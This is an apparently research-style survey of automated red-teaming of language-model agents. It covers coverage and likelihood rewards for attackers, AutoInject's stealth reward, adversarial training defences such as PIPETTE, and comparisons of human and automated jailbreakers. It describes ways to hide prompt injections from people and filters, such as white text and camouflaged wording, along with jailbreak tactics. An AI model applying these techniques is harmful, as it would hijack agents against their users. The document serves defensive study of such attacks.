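The larger model's rating gives essential parts of a technique twice the weight of minor ones. Suppose a technique has two essential parts and one minor part, for a total weight of 5. If the dictionary explains one essential part and the minor one, it covers 3 of 5, or 60%, which earns a rating of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The missing essential part lowers this to 1, which converts to a score of 0. A familiar technique with one new essential part can therefore count as completely new.

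A successful attack with a familiar technique might score 0.9 and earn a coverage reward of 0.1, while one with a new technique might score 0.2 and earn 0.8. Failed attacks earn nothing, as in CoFiBreak.

The attacker still earns its ordinary reward for success. The program normalizes the two rewards separately within each group of six attempts and gives coverage half the weight. (A small reward for the right format makes no difference here.) Suppose that three attempts fail, two succeed with the familiar technique and one succeeds with the new one:

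| Attempt | Success reward | Coverage reward | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 0 | −1.29 |
| Familiar technique | 1 | 0.1 | +0.88 |
| New technique | 1 | 0.8 | +2.10 |

With the success reward alone, all three successes would get +1. With the coverage reward, training pushes the attacker more than twice as hard towards the new technique, but it still reinforces the familiar one. The coverage reward also helps when all six attempts succeed, because PIPETTE's attacker can still learn which successes were new. An attacker trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group.

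### Why the dictionary has to grow

If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one technique missing from it and keep earning 0.8 for it for the rest of training. The program therefore rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps. It adds explanations from attacks that scored below 0.5, because adding every success would let near-copies crowd out the rest.

Each dictionary also has to keep the old explanations. If it covered only the latest attacks, the attacker could use technique A until it stopped earning rewards, switch to B, and return to A once the dictionary no longer covered it.

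Rebuilding the dictionary still leaves some room for repetition. The attacker makes 72 attempts per step, so it can use a new technique about 1,800 times before the next dictionary includes it. The dictionary's size is also fixed at 32 components. If the attacker finds many more techniques than that, several may have to share a component, and rare ones could start to look new again.

This method resembles the Frank-Wolfe approach of Li and colleagues, but it penalises techniques instead of prompts and uses one attacker throughout. It also leaves the target unchanged until the attacker has finished, so it avoids the repeated retraining used in Active Attacks.

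### How much ground the attackers covered

To see whether RL-Hammer and PISmith kept finding new techniques, the team built a series of dictionaries from each attacker's successes, adding those from another 25 steps each time. They then scored how well each dictionary explained the ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. If an attacker keeps discovering techniques that other attacks also use, this score should rise.

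RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's stayed flat or gradually fell after the first two dictionaries. The score for PIPETTE's attacker eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B.

PISmith's downward drift is odd because each dictionary draws on all the earlier successes as well as the new ones, and the number of techniques found can't fall. The team suggests that repeated attacks dominate the dictionary as the collection grows, leaving less room for rare techniques. If so, the curves partly measure how evenly an attacker uses its techniques, rather than just how many it has found. That evenness may still matter for training.

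ChatInject is also only one family of attacks, so an attacker could discover many other techniques and still score poorly because none of them resembles a fake chat marker. The curves support the claim that the two older attackers repeated themselves, but a test with several unrelated families would be more convincing.

### What the new collection adds

The team trained the same two models on PIPETTE's attacks, using the same two standard methods as before. This comparison leaves out PIPETTE's new defence training.

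| Target | Training tasks broken at least once | Attacks collected | Worst case after reinforcement learning | Worst case after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.07% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks produced the lowest worst-case hijacking rates in all four settings. It left Qwen3-4B open to hijacking on 1 of the 40 tasks, compared with 5 for PISmith's attacks and 6 for RL-Hammer's.

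But PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most tasks and collected the most attacks, so the result is also consistent with the view that more successes make a better defence. The comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer is evidence against quantity being the whole explanation, but it can't show how much of PIPETTE's gain comes from variety.

The attackers also sampled the training tasks differently. At each step, PIPETTE's attacker made 6 attempts at each of 12 tasks, while PISmith made 16 at each of 4 tasks and RL-Hammer made 32 at each of 4. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE's attacker therefore drew tasks 3,000 times, and the other two attackers drew them 1,000 times each. Drawing tasks more often gives an attacker more chances to break each one at least once, which could make the collection more varied even without a coverage reward.

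The paper includes no run that removes only the coverage reward. A better test would be to train PIPETTE's attacker with and without that reward, take the same number of successful attacks from each run, and train a target on each set. If the targets were equally robust, any gain in robustness would have come from the sampling or some other part of the method.

### What the new defence training adds

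The standard methods often made the agents worse at their ordinary work. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on RL-Hammer's attacks cut its success on tasks without injections from 40% to 15%. One likely reason is that the agents learned to give up whenever a document looked suspicious.

PIPETTE's defence training has two stages meant to prevent this. The agent first learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for making these checks.

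The second addition scores individual tokens (words or parts of words). During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is. The program calculates how likely the agent would be to write each token after a note telling it to ignore the injection, and again after a note telling it to obey. The token's reward is based on

ln(probability with the "ignore" note / probability with the "obey" note)

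A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 gets a reward of ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3, or about +1.1, and one with those probabilities reversed gets about −1.1. The program then subtracts the average and limits extreme values. The agent can use these per-token rewards to find where it went wrong, which it couldn't do with a single reward for the whole task.

The table shows these additions separately for Qwen3-4B. All three trained versions used the attacks from PIPETTE's attacker. The first two columns come from tests with ChatInject on 420 tasks, and the last comes from 97 tasks with no injection.

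| Defence training | Attack success rate | User tasks finished under attack | User tasks finished with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the checks and token rewards | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks accounts for nearly all the fall in ChatInject's success rate. The additions to this training mostly help the agent complete its tasks. The final agent completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, three more than the undefended agent, so the safest conclusion is that the training did not hurt its performance on them.

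The additions may matter more against an adversary who keeps rewriting the injection. On Llama-3.1-8B, the worst-case hijack rate was 25% to 27.5% after reinforcement learning on the older attackers' collections, and 10% after reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's. With the full defence training, TAP hijacked none of the 40 tasks and the genetic search hijacked one. The new collection and the new defence training both seem to have helped, although the gain from the full defence training amounts to only a few tasks.

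The team also trained two larger models with the full system. The genetic search hijacked Qwen3.6-27B on 70% of the 40 tasks before training and 5% afterwards. Its success rate on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 92.5% to 10%. Both models kept nearly all their ability on ordinary tasks, but Qwen3.6-27B finished fewer user tasks under the genetic search, 90% compared with 97.5%. The combined system therefore works on models of up to 27 billion parameters, but the coverage reward's contribution is unknown because the team didn't train the larger models on the other attackers' collections.

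### Variety in other experiments

Other research also links varied attacks to stronger defended models. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on their GFlowNet attacks resisted other learned attackers, and Zhao and colleagues got their most robust chatbot by training on DiveR-CT's attacks.

In a broader comparison, Yun and colleagues trained each of four small models to refuse one attacker's prompts, then measured how often it resisted prompts from a range of attackers.

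| Source of the training attacks | Average share of attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.6% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with periodic retraining of the target | 99.7% |

The novelty bonus made almost no difference. The gap of 1.4 percentage points was smaller than the variation between runs, about 3 points. The two GFlowNet methods produced the largest gains. This fits the idea that a target benefits more from varied kinds of attack than from varied wording, although the attackers also used different training algorithms.

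These experiments all used harmful requests, so *PIPETTE* is the only one of these studies that tests whether variety helps against planted prompt injections.

### Can the attacker fool the dictionary?

PIPETTE's reward depends on a language model with only 1.7 billion parameters to describe the attacks and one with 14 billion to grade them. The team hasn't checked the grader against human judgements, which it acknowledges as a limitation. This is a serious gap, since the judge in Wen and colleagues' experiment was wrong so often.

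One advantage of the dictionary over that judge is that it should make cheating harder to repeat. If the attacker adds an irrelevant question to an old trick, the describing model might label this a new distraction technique. That technique would then enter the dictionary, and the next irrelevant question should earn little reward. To keep cheating this way, the attacker would have to find padding that the describing model describes differently each time.

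Checking whether the rewarded attacks use new techniques would take fairly little work. People could sort a few hundred attacks by technique without seeing the scores. If they put many of the highest-rewarded attacks in the same group, the attacker has learned to produce unusual descriptions rather than new techniques.

### Stronger targets and realistic attacks

The controlled comparisons used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the best current agents, which matters for both the results and the reward. The coverage reward is zero whenever an attack fails, so the attacker would rarely earn it against a target that resists nearly everything. Similarly, the team says it stopped after one round because an attacker starting afresh against the hardened model might succeed too rarely to learn. A developer with a strong target might need to start with an easier one, as RL-Hammer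 does, or reward partial progress.

The final tests also limited the attacker's strength. A model with 4 billion parameters rewrote the injections, and it had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE's defence. Nobody trained a new attacker against the finished agents, so a stronger adversary might still find techniques that the first attacker missed.

Like a novelty bonus, the coverage reward does not measure whether an attack is realistic. It is also small for a common attack, such as a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions, once that attack is in the dictionary.

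This is less of a problem for training the target than it sounds. PIPETTE keeps every successful attack, including the familiar ones, and an agent that learns to resist a strange technique may also resist a similar but more realistic one. But the mix of techniques in the collection depends on what was rewarded, so it isn't a reliable estimate of which attacks are likely. Developers can supplement the training set with common attacks that the attacker neglected.

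## How can natural wording and stealth be built into the reward?

Under a hard limit, a permitted message that thousands of people might type counts the same as one that nobody would. A soft limit lowers the reward for unlikely attacks without forbidding them, so a strange attack is worth using only if it works well enough to make up for the lost reward.

### The most likely way to fail

The idea comes from adaptive stress testing, a method for safety-critical systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars. A tester can nearly always make these systems fail somehow. For example, another car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the failure that is most likely to happen. They train an attacker that controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as wind, sensor noise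 or other vehicles. It solves this problem:

maximise p(x₀) × p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ), provided that the simulation ends in a failure

Each x is the disturbance at one step, and p is its probability in the current situation, according to a model built from expert knowledge or data. During training, the attacker receives ln p as a reward at each step, which turns the product into a sum. At the end, it receives a fixed reward if it caused a failure, or a penalty that grows with how far it was from causing one. If the fixed reward is large enough, the attacker first learns to cause a failure and then searches for a more probable one.

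The researchers used the method on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They also describe a version that looks for situations where a new system fails but an older one doesn't. A developer could use the same idea to find what a new language model gets wrong that the previous release got right.

The most likely failure isn't always useful, though. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so the car's designers had nothing to fix. In the third, the car had ignored a pedestrian until they stepped into the road, which suggests making it look beyond the kerb. The researchers propose counting only collisions that are the car's fault.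 GPT-Red's attackers caused a similar problem when they exploited ambiguous instructions instead of real weaknesses.

### ASTPrompter

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, applied the method to language models. Leaving out two scaling factors, their reward is

harm of the reply + harm of the attack and reply together + γ × (log-likelihood of the attack / its length)

The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 gives each harm score. The log-likelihood is the log of the probability that the target would generate the attack, and γ sets the weight of this term.

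The attacker and target were both copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The target was a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as a chatbot. The attacker and target took turns continuing a harmless Reddit conversation, with the attacker going first and each taking three turns. The table gives the share of the target's replies that the classifier judged unsafe, and the perplexity of the attacker's text. Lower perplexity means more probable text. A perplexity of 39 means that the target was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 39 equally likely ones.

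| Source of the attacks | Unsafe replies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 39 |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts known to draw toxic text | 7.4% | 34 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier trained attacker | 5.7% | 83 |
| People trying to draw unsafe replies | 3.0% | 72 |
| Untrained model | 2.6% | 21 |

ASTPrompter got far more unsafe replies than the other methods while its text stayed fairly probable. The paper's summary describes ASTPrompter's inputs as 2.1 times more likely, which matches the comparison with AdvPrompter. The fine-tuned model, the strongest of the other methods, produced slightly more probable text than ASTPrompter.

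These results come from one training run and provide little evidence about jailbreaks, because a base model has no refusals to overcome. The choice of target also barely affected the results. Replies from four different target models had average harm scores of 0.66 to 0.76 when the attacker was built on Mistral 7B, and 0.06 to 0.07 when it was built on the much smaller TinyLlama. The attackers may mostly have learned to steer a conversation in an unpleasant direction, which any base model would then continue.

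### How much should likelihood count?

Suppose the reward is success + w × log-likelihood. Attack A works 60% of the time and has a log-likelihood of −40. Attack B works 20% of the time and has a log-likelihood of −12. A harmless greeting never works, but its log-likelihood is −5.

| Weight (w) | Attack A | Attack B | Greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | **0.20** | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| 0.02 | −0.20 | **−0.04** | −0.10 |
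| 0.05 | −1.40 | −0.40 | **−0.25** |

A scores highest below a weight of about 0.014 (0.4 / 28), B scores highest between that and about 0.029, and the greeting scores highest above that. As with a novelty bonus, only a narrow range of weights gives the designer what they want. Adaptive stress testing avoids the greeting problem by requiring failure, so a harmless input can't be selected, however probable it is.

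Even a weight of 0.02 is tiny if the likelihoods are taken literally. A difference of 28 in log-likelihood makes B about 1.4 trillion times as probable as A. If those were the chances of an adversary trying each attack, B would cause far more harm, and the designer should multiply success by probability instead of adding a small bonus. A designer who uses a weight of 0.02 is treating likelihood as a rough guide to style. Li and colleagues aim for the multiplicative balance by training their investigators to imitate the distribution of prompts that lead to a given behaviour, in which a prompt's share is proportional to its probability times its chance of producing the behaviour.

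Length also complicates the comparison. If A has 40 tokens and B has 10, their average log-likelihoods per token are −1.0 and −1.2. A would score higher at any weight under a reward like ASTPrompter's, which divides by length. But a long, ordinary message can have a good average even if it contains a bizarre phrase. Some filters therefore calculate perplexity separately for each short stretch of text and flag the whole text if any stretch scores too high, as *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) describes.

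### What likelihood measures

Adversaries don't necessarily write text that a language model rates as probable. In Hardy and colleagues' results, the human-written attacks had a perplexity of 72, compared with 21 for the untrained model's text. A likelihood reward would therefore push an attacker away from how these people wrote and towards how the model writes. Likewise, an order to disregard earlier instructions is improbable in a hotel review, yet Khodayari and colleagues found mostly blunt orders on the web.

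A filter for natural wording can also reject realistic attacks because they aren't in English. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* uses a filter based on how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens, most of them English. The researchers set it to accept 99.9% of natural text. It rejected 0.3% of a set of harmful requests in English, but 37.7% of the same requests in French and 68.7% in Finnish.

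Passing such a filter also doesn't make an attack natural, because every pair of tokens can be common even if the whole makes no sense. The filter blocked the strongest token-swapping attacks in their original form. But when the researchers restricted the best of these attacks to tokens that would pass, its average success rate across ten models fell only from 89% to 82%. An attack that a language model writes in fluent sentences succeeded 13% of the time.

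The KL penalty described earlier also pulls the attacker towards ordinary text. For a single attack, it can be split into two parts:

β × ln(attacker's probability) − β × ln(starting model's probability)

Because the whole expression is subtracted from the reward, the second part works as a likelihood reward with weight β. The first part discourages the attacker from concentrating on any one text. For example, if two attacks work equally well and have log-likelihoods of −12 and −14 under the starting model, an attacker with an ideal KL penalty would use them in a ratio of about 7 to 1. With only a likelihood reward, it would always use the first. Rewarding likelihood alone can therefore make mode collapse worse. PISmith's entropy bonus does the opposite by keeping only the first part.

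### Searching for kinds of request

More recently, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, avoid scoring the wording by searching for categories of request, such as requests for a numbered list of prison survival tools. They argue that methods that optimise individual prompts, including Li and colleagues' investigators, find finely tuned wording that is unlikely to occur even in a very large deployment.

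They collected 1.4 million real user queries from public datasets and had a model describe each one's topic, tone and format. They then trained one model to propose categories and another to write typical queries within a category. In the reinforcement learning version, only the first model learns from the reward, which depends on how badly the target answers 16 queries from the category. The second model never learns which queries the target answers badly, so its queries keep the style of the real ones.

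The search found that GPT-4.1-mini often recommended illegal weapons when asked for prison survival tools, and that Llama 3.1 8B often predicted AI would rule humanity when asked for a timeline of the distant future. In every comparison, the search found categories that drew more serious violations than those found by random sampling with the same budget of about 100,000 queries.

Without further limits, many of the results looked like deliberate jailbreaks. Rahn and colleagues were more interested in ordinary users, so they added a filter that gives the lowest reward to queries that ask too openly for bad behaviour. The designer can adjust how hostile a request the filter allows.

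This is a better source of natural wording than a general language model's likelihoods, but the search's objective doesn't reward common categories. One published category covers queries in Russian that ask for a set number of bad things about Paris, based on honest accounts from tourists. Each query is plausible, but few people may ever send one. The method also looks for failures in ordinary use, and criminals may not write like the people in public chat datasets.

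### Stealth towards whom?

Natural wording can help an attack go unnoticed, but the two aren't the same, and stealth depends on who is looking.

| Observer | What the observer usually sees | An attack that it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| The affected person | The agent's answer, and perhaps the page as displayed | White text on a white page |
| An automatic filter | The raw text | An instruction in the style of the document around it |
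| The target | Everything in its input | Text that looks like its own reasoning |

*Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) gives an example of hiding an attack from a person, in which a student puts an instruction in white text in their homework so that an AI grader reads it but a human grader doesn't. Most injections hidden in web pages work similarly. A likelihood reward wouldn't help the attacker here, because the human grader doesn't see the instruction however it is worded.

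Whether an injection gets past a filter often depends on its wording. *Blind Spots in the Guard* (2026) tested injections written in the professional style of the surrounding document. In 135 trials with Llama 3.1 8B, a detector accustomed to obvious injections missed 90.3% of them, and it labelled nearly all of the missed ones clean with high confidence.

The reward for success already covers most of the third kind, because a target that recognises an attack will usually refuse to carry it out. A separate bonus for fooling the target would mostly reward the same thing twice.

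### AutoInject

Stealth towards a person can also depend on what happens afterwards. If an agent sends a stranger the user's data but never finishes the user's task, the user may start asking questions. AutoInject, which Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, introduced in February 2026, rewards injections that leave the user's own task working. Its reward is

0.7 × attack success + 0.3 × user's task completed + γ × comparison score

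An attack that succeeds but ruins the user's task earns 0.7 from the first two terms, and one that succeeds and preserves the task earns 1. Suppose a quiet attack always preserves the task, while a disruptive one always succeeds but ruins it. The quiet attack then earns more on average if it succeeds more than about 57% of the time. An injection that does nothing still earns 0.3 for leaving the task intact.

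The comparison score lets the attacker learn even when every attack in a group fails. A second model provides this score by estimating the probability that the new attack is more promising than the best one so far. The score's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as the attacker uses up its queries.

The attacker is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It writes up to 30 tokens after a fixed message that poses as the user, and it can make up to 260 queries for each pair of user task and injected goal. Chen and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks that *PIPETTE* also used. They used 949 pairs for the first three models and 144 banking pairs for Claude.

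| Target | Attack success, best fixed template | Attack success, AutoInject | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% | 48.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% | 80.4% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 12.6% | 75.0% | 98.5% |

AutoInject also succeeded on 21.9% of 32 hard pairs against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, while the best template succeeded once.

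Three of the four agents seem to complete the user's task more often under attack than without one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for preserving the user's task, but their counting method probably explains much of it. They count a pair as preserved if any attempt achieved both goals, or if every attack failed and the agent finished the user's task. Repeated attempts give an agent more chances to complete a task it sometimes fails.

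Repeated attempts also explain some of the attack success. On the banking tasks, AutoInject broke 97.7% of pairs with GPT-4.1-nano, and a version without training or the comparison score still broke 90.5%. Training mattered more on GPT-5-nano, where the full method broke 36.6% and the stripped-down version 17.4%. But both versions preserved the user's task in 87.5% of pairs there. The paper's main ablations don't remove the reward for preserving the task, so it is unclear how much that reward contributes.

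A real attacker often can't tell whether the user's task was completed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and test attacks that they prepared on one model and reused on others without further feedback. With a fixed goal and different banking tasks, the agents' performance on the users' tasks stayed fairly close to normal. Across different kinds of task, the attacks lost much of their stealth. In a test with only eight pairs, the reused attacks succeeded 55.8% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model completed only 6.7% of the users' tasks, down from 50%. On the same pairs, AutoInject beat the RL-Hammer attacker of Wen and colleagues on four of five models, despite training on far fewer tasks.

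AutoInject's wording can also be very conspicuous. Some of its most reusable attacks are strings of unrelated words that repeat a term from church liturgy, and one worked on 70 of the 949 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user who sees only the finished task might not notice the attack, but anyone who opened the email containing it would find it bizarre. Training included a KL penalty, which should have discouraged such text, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the words came from examples in the attacker's prompt. If so, the starting model would have assigned them fairly high probability, and the penalty would have done little to remove them.

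### When does rewarding stealth improve a test?

A stealth reward makes a test more realistic if the observer exists in the real system and the attacker has a reason to avoid being noticed by it. An attacker who wants an agent to keep leaking a company's email for months needs the user to suspect nothing, but one who wants a single payment may not care what the user notices an hour later. Rewarding both for letting the agent complete the user's task would make the second attacker less realistic.

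The observer also has to be able to act. AgentDojo assumes that an agent carries out an instruction immediately, but Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification first. Against such an agent, keeping the user's task intact is no longer enough, because the injection may also have to work after the agent has checked with the user.

If the product has a filter, the simplest approach is to include it in the test and reward only attacks that get through the whole system. Suppose a blunt attack works on the model 60% of the time but gets past the filter only 5% of the time, while a quieter one works 20% of the time and gets past the filter 80% of the time. If these chances are independent, the blunt attack succeeds overall 3% of the time and the quieter one 16%. The designer doesn't have to choose a weight for stealth, and the attacker gets no extra reward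 for being more fluent than necessary.

The attacker may learn the quirks of one detector. For example, the token-swapping attacks adapted to the perplexity filter by learning which pairs of tokens it accepts. A developer who ships that filter needs to know about this weakness. But if the filter was only a stand-in for a human reader, the attacks show very little about what a person would notice. Testing the finished attacks on a different kind of detector and showing a sample to people would help distinguish general stealth from a trick that beats one program.

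A stealth reward can also hide weaknesses in the model itself. In the example above, an attacker trained only against the whole system would learn to use the quiet attack, and the developer might never learn about the blunt one that works 60% of the time. If someone later uses the same model without the filter, the blunt attack becomes the more serious problem. Training one attacker with the filter and another without it would reveal both attacks.

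Stealthy attacks are most useful to a developer when the detector can be improved, and some detectors improve much more than others. In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, targeted changes reduced the gap between detecting obvious and camouflaged injections by 78.7% for a Gemini model, but by only 10.2% for Llama. For Llama, finding more camouflaged attacks would mostly confirm a problem the developer already knew about, so it would make more sense to replace the detector or limit what the agent can do.

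## Do learned attackers find what people find, and can human records guide them?

In 2024, people were clearly better than automated attackers at jailbreaking defended models. By 2026, a trained attacker, GPT-Red, could easily beat people on a fixed set of scenarios. But these comparisons count successes, so they don't show whether people and machines find the same kinds of attack. Developers can give an attacker records of human attacks to learn from, but it may then overlook attacks nobody has recorded.

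### People against six automated attacks

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through an ordinary chat window. For each of 240 harmful requests, one person had 30 minutes to get a full answer. A second person started over if the first got only part of an answer, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. For the automated attacks, a request counts as broken if any one of them succeeded.

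| Defence | People | Automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR, which disrupts the model's internal signals when it starts to produce harmful text | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT, which trains the model against tampering with those signals | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET, a commercial relative of RR | 70.4% | 0% (three attacks only, from CYGNET's own paper) |

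The automated scores poorly predicted how often people would break each defence. The scores for RR and LAT differed by less than 2 percentage points, but people's success rate was 24 points higher against LAT. Li and colleagues also note that people had more success against CYGNET than against RR, although automated attacks had never broken CYGNET. That example is weaker, because CYGNET's automated figures come from another team and possibly a different system prompt. For the three defences that Li's team tested in the same way, the order from strongest to weakest was the same under human and automated attack.

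Each automated attack had to work in a single message, while about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from having more than one turn. Li's team warns against comparing the human and automated figures one-to-one, and notes that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more. A successful human attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

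The red-teamers' comments suggest that they also succeeded because they changed tactics to suit each defence. RR produced gibberish when certain words came up, so they gave new names to the things those words described. One red-teamer relied on a game of opposites against CYGNET, found it almost useless against LAT, and switched to asking for a particular tone of voice.

### Twelve defences and 500 contestants

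In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their original tests. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and their success rate was above 90% for most of the 12. They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to hijack agents by planting text in the output of the agents' tools.

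People in the competition and an automated search attacked 29 of the same scenarios. The search keeps its best attacks in a MAP-Elites grid and has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. It broke 69% of the scenarios, while the competitors together broke all 29. Three people each attempted every scenario. The best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

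The 100% is therefore the contestants' combined result. If each contestant had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one of 100 would break it more than 99% of the time. The search ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues think several runs would help it a lot, because its results vary widely from run to run.

They give other reasons why such comparisons are hard. Contestants range from experts to beginners, and some submit the same thing repeatedly, so an average over all attempts understates how strong the good ones are. Counting attempts favours people, though, because a machine can make hundreds in the time a person writes one. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

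In one of their scenarios, 9.3% of the contestants' attempts worked on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent, but 23.8% worked when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent that much easier to hijack. The rise more likely reflects who tried each version and what they had already learned.

The contestants' situation also differed from a criminal's. They knew the user's task, could watch the agent's reasoning as it worked, and could win $200 for the shortest successful attack on a challenge. A criminal sees much less, has no reason to keep the attack short, and may have to worry about getting caught. A competition is therefore good evidence of what skilled people can do to an agent, but much weaker evidence of what criminals will try.

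### What scripts add

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (April 2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about people and machines. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people attack protected language models, for example to extract a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand.

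The people using automation had usually written or adapted a script, so the comparison is between people with and without tools. In more than half of the "automated" cases, the user had also worked by hand. Those users solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for users who only ran scripts.

Much of the advantage seems to come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. One script got a model to reveal a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, using a slight misspelling of the table's name. Few people would have kept going that long, but someone working manually extracted a secret in 12 attempts by presenting it as the answer to a riddle.

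Successful manual attacks were also quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. But as Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, people don't usually write scripts for challenges they can solve in two minutes. The users who do write scripts may also be more skilled or more determined, which would raise the success rate of automated attacks even if the scripts themselves didn't help.

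### Stronger models make stronger attackers

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (May 2025). They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse. Each attacker then used published methods that imitate human jailbreakers, and made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

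Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, succeeded more often. Success fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. If a is the attacker's score, t the target's and S the success rate, the typical relationship was

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

ln(S / (1 − S)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
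|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 70% | 70% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

Panfilov and colleagues use this curve to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They give a person a score of 89.8%, which would mean a success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 95%. But no people took part in the experiment, and a talent for talking a model round may have little to do with exam results. (Among the models, scores on social-science questions predicted success better than scores on science and engineering.)

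The attackers had also not been trained to attack, and such training made a large difference for Slingshot, the small attacker that learned to send short commands. Safety training can move the target off the curve too, as it did for four early Llama models that were far harder to break than their scores predicted. The curve is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary model can do when prompted to attack, but a poor guide to the limits of a trained attacker.

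### Do they use the same techniques?

There is less evidence about techniques than about success rates. When Nasr and colleagues looked over the attacks from their automated search, they noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. This is unsurprising, since Gemini's training data presumably includes much of both.

Panfilov and colleagues list several techniques that people discovered and that automated methods tend not to produce unaided, such as spreading a request over several messages, phrasing it in the past tense and splitting it into pieces. Once found, these techniques work on many models. People, in turn, often miss the strings of odd tokens that gradient searches find. A developer who wants a learned attacker to cover the attacks people find can give it human attacks to work with.

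### Mining tactics from real chats

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) introduced a way to turn chat logs into a library of tactics:

1. **Collect.** The researchers took single-message conversations from two large public logs and kept those that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They then kept only the 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful reply from a model with light safety training.
2. **Label.** They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 searched the rest for those tactics and for new ones.
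3. **Merge.** GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of a tactic. Grouping the ones with similar definitions left 5,688 clusters.
4. **Combine.** To make an attack, the program picks several tactics at random, and a language model rewrites a harmful request to use them.
5. **Filter.** Two classifiers discard attacks that have changed the subject or lost their harmful purpose.

The clusters include tactics that researchers had not systematically documented, such as putting a content warning before the harmful part or wrapping it in humour. Three automated methods produced only 118 to 162 clusters each. These counts don't by themselves show that people are more inventive, because the researchers examined about 400 attacks from each automated method and more than 40 times as many from people, and a larger sample nearly always contains more clusters. The human prompts did combine more tactics, averaging 6.3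 per prompt compared with 3.9 to 4.7 for the automated methods.

The researchers compared WildTeaming with three other attackers on 159 harmful requests. PAIR has a model propose an attack and revise it after each reply. AutoDAN starts from complete jailbreaks that people have written and evolves them. The third is Zou and colleagues' gradient search. The table shows results against Vicuna 7B, a small open model, and omits the gradient search because it took too much computing to test for variety. The "variety score" averages the chances of finding at least one, two, three, four and five different attacks on a request within 30 tries.

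| Attacker | Requests broken | Variety score | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 0.53 |
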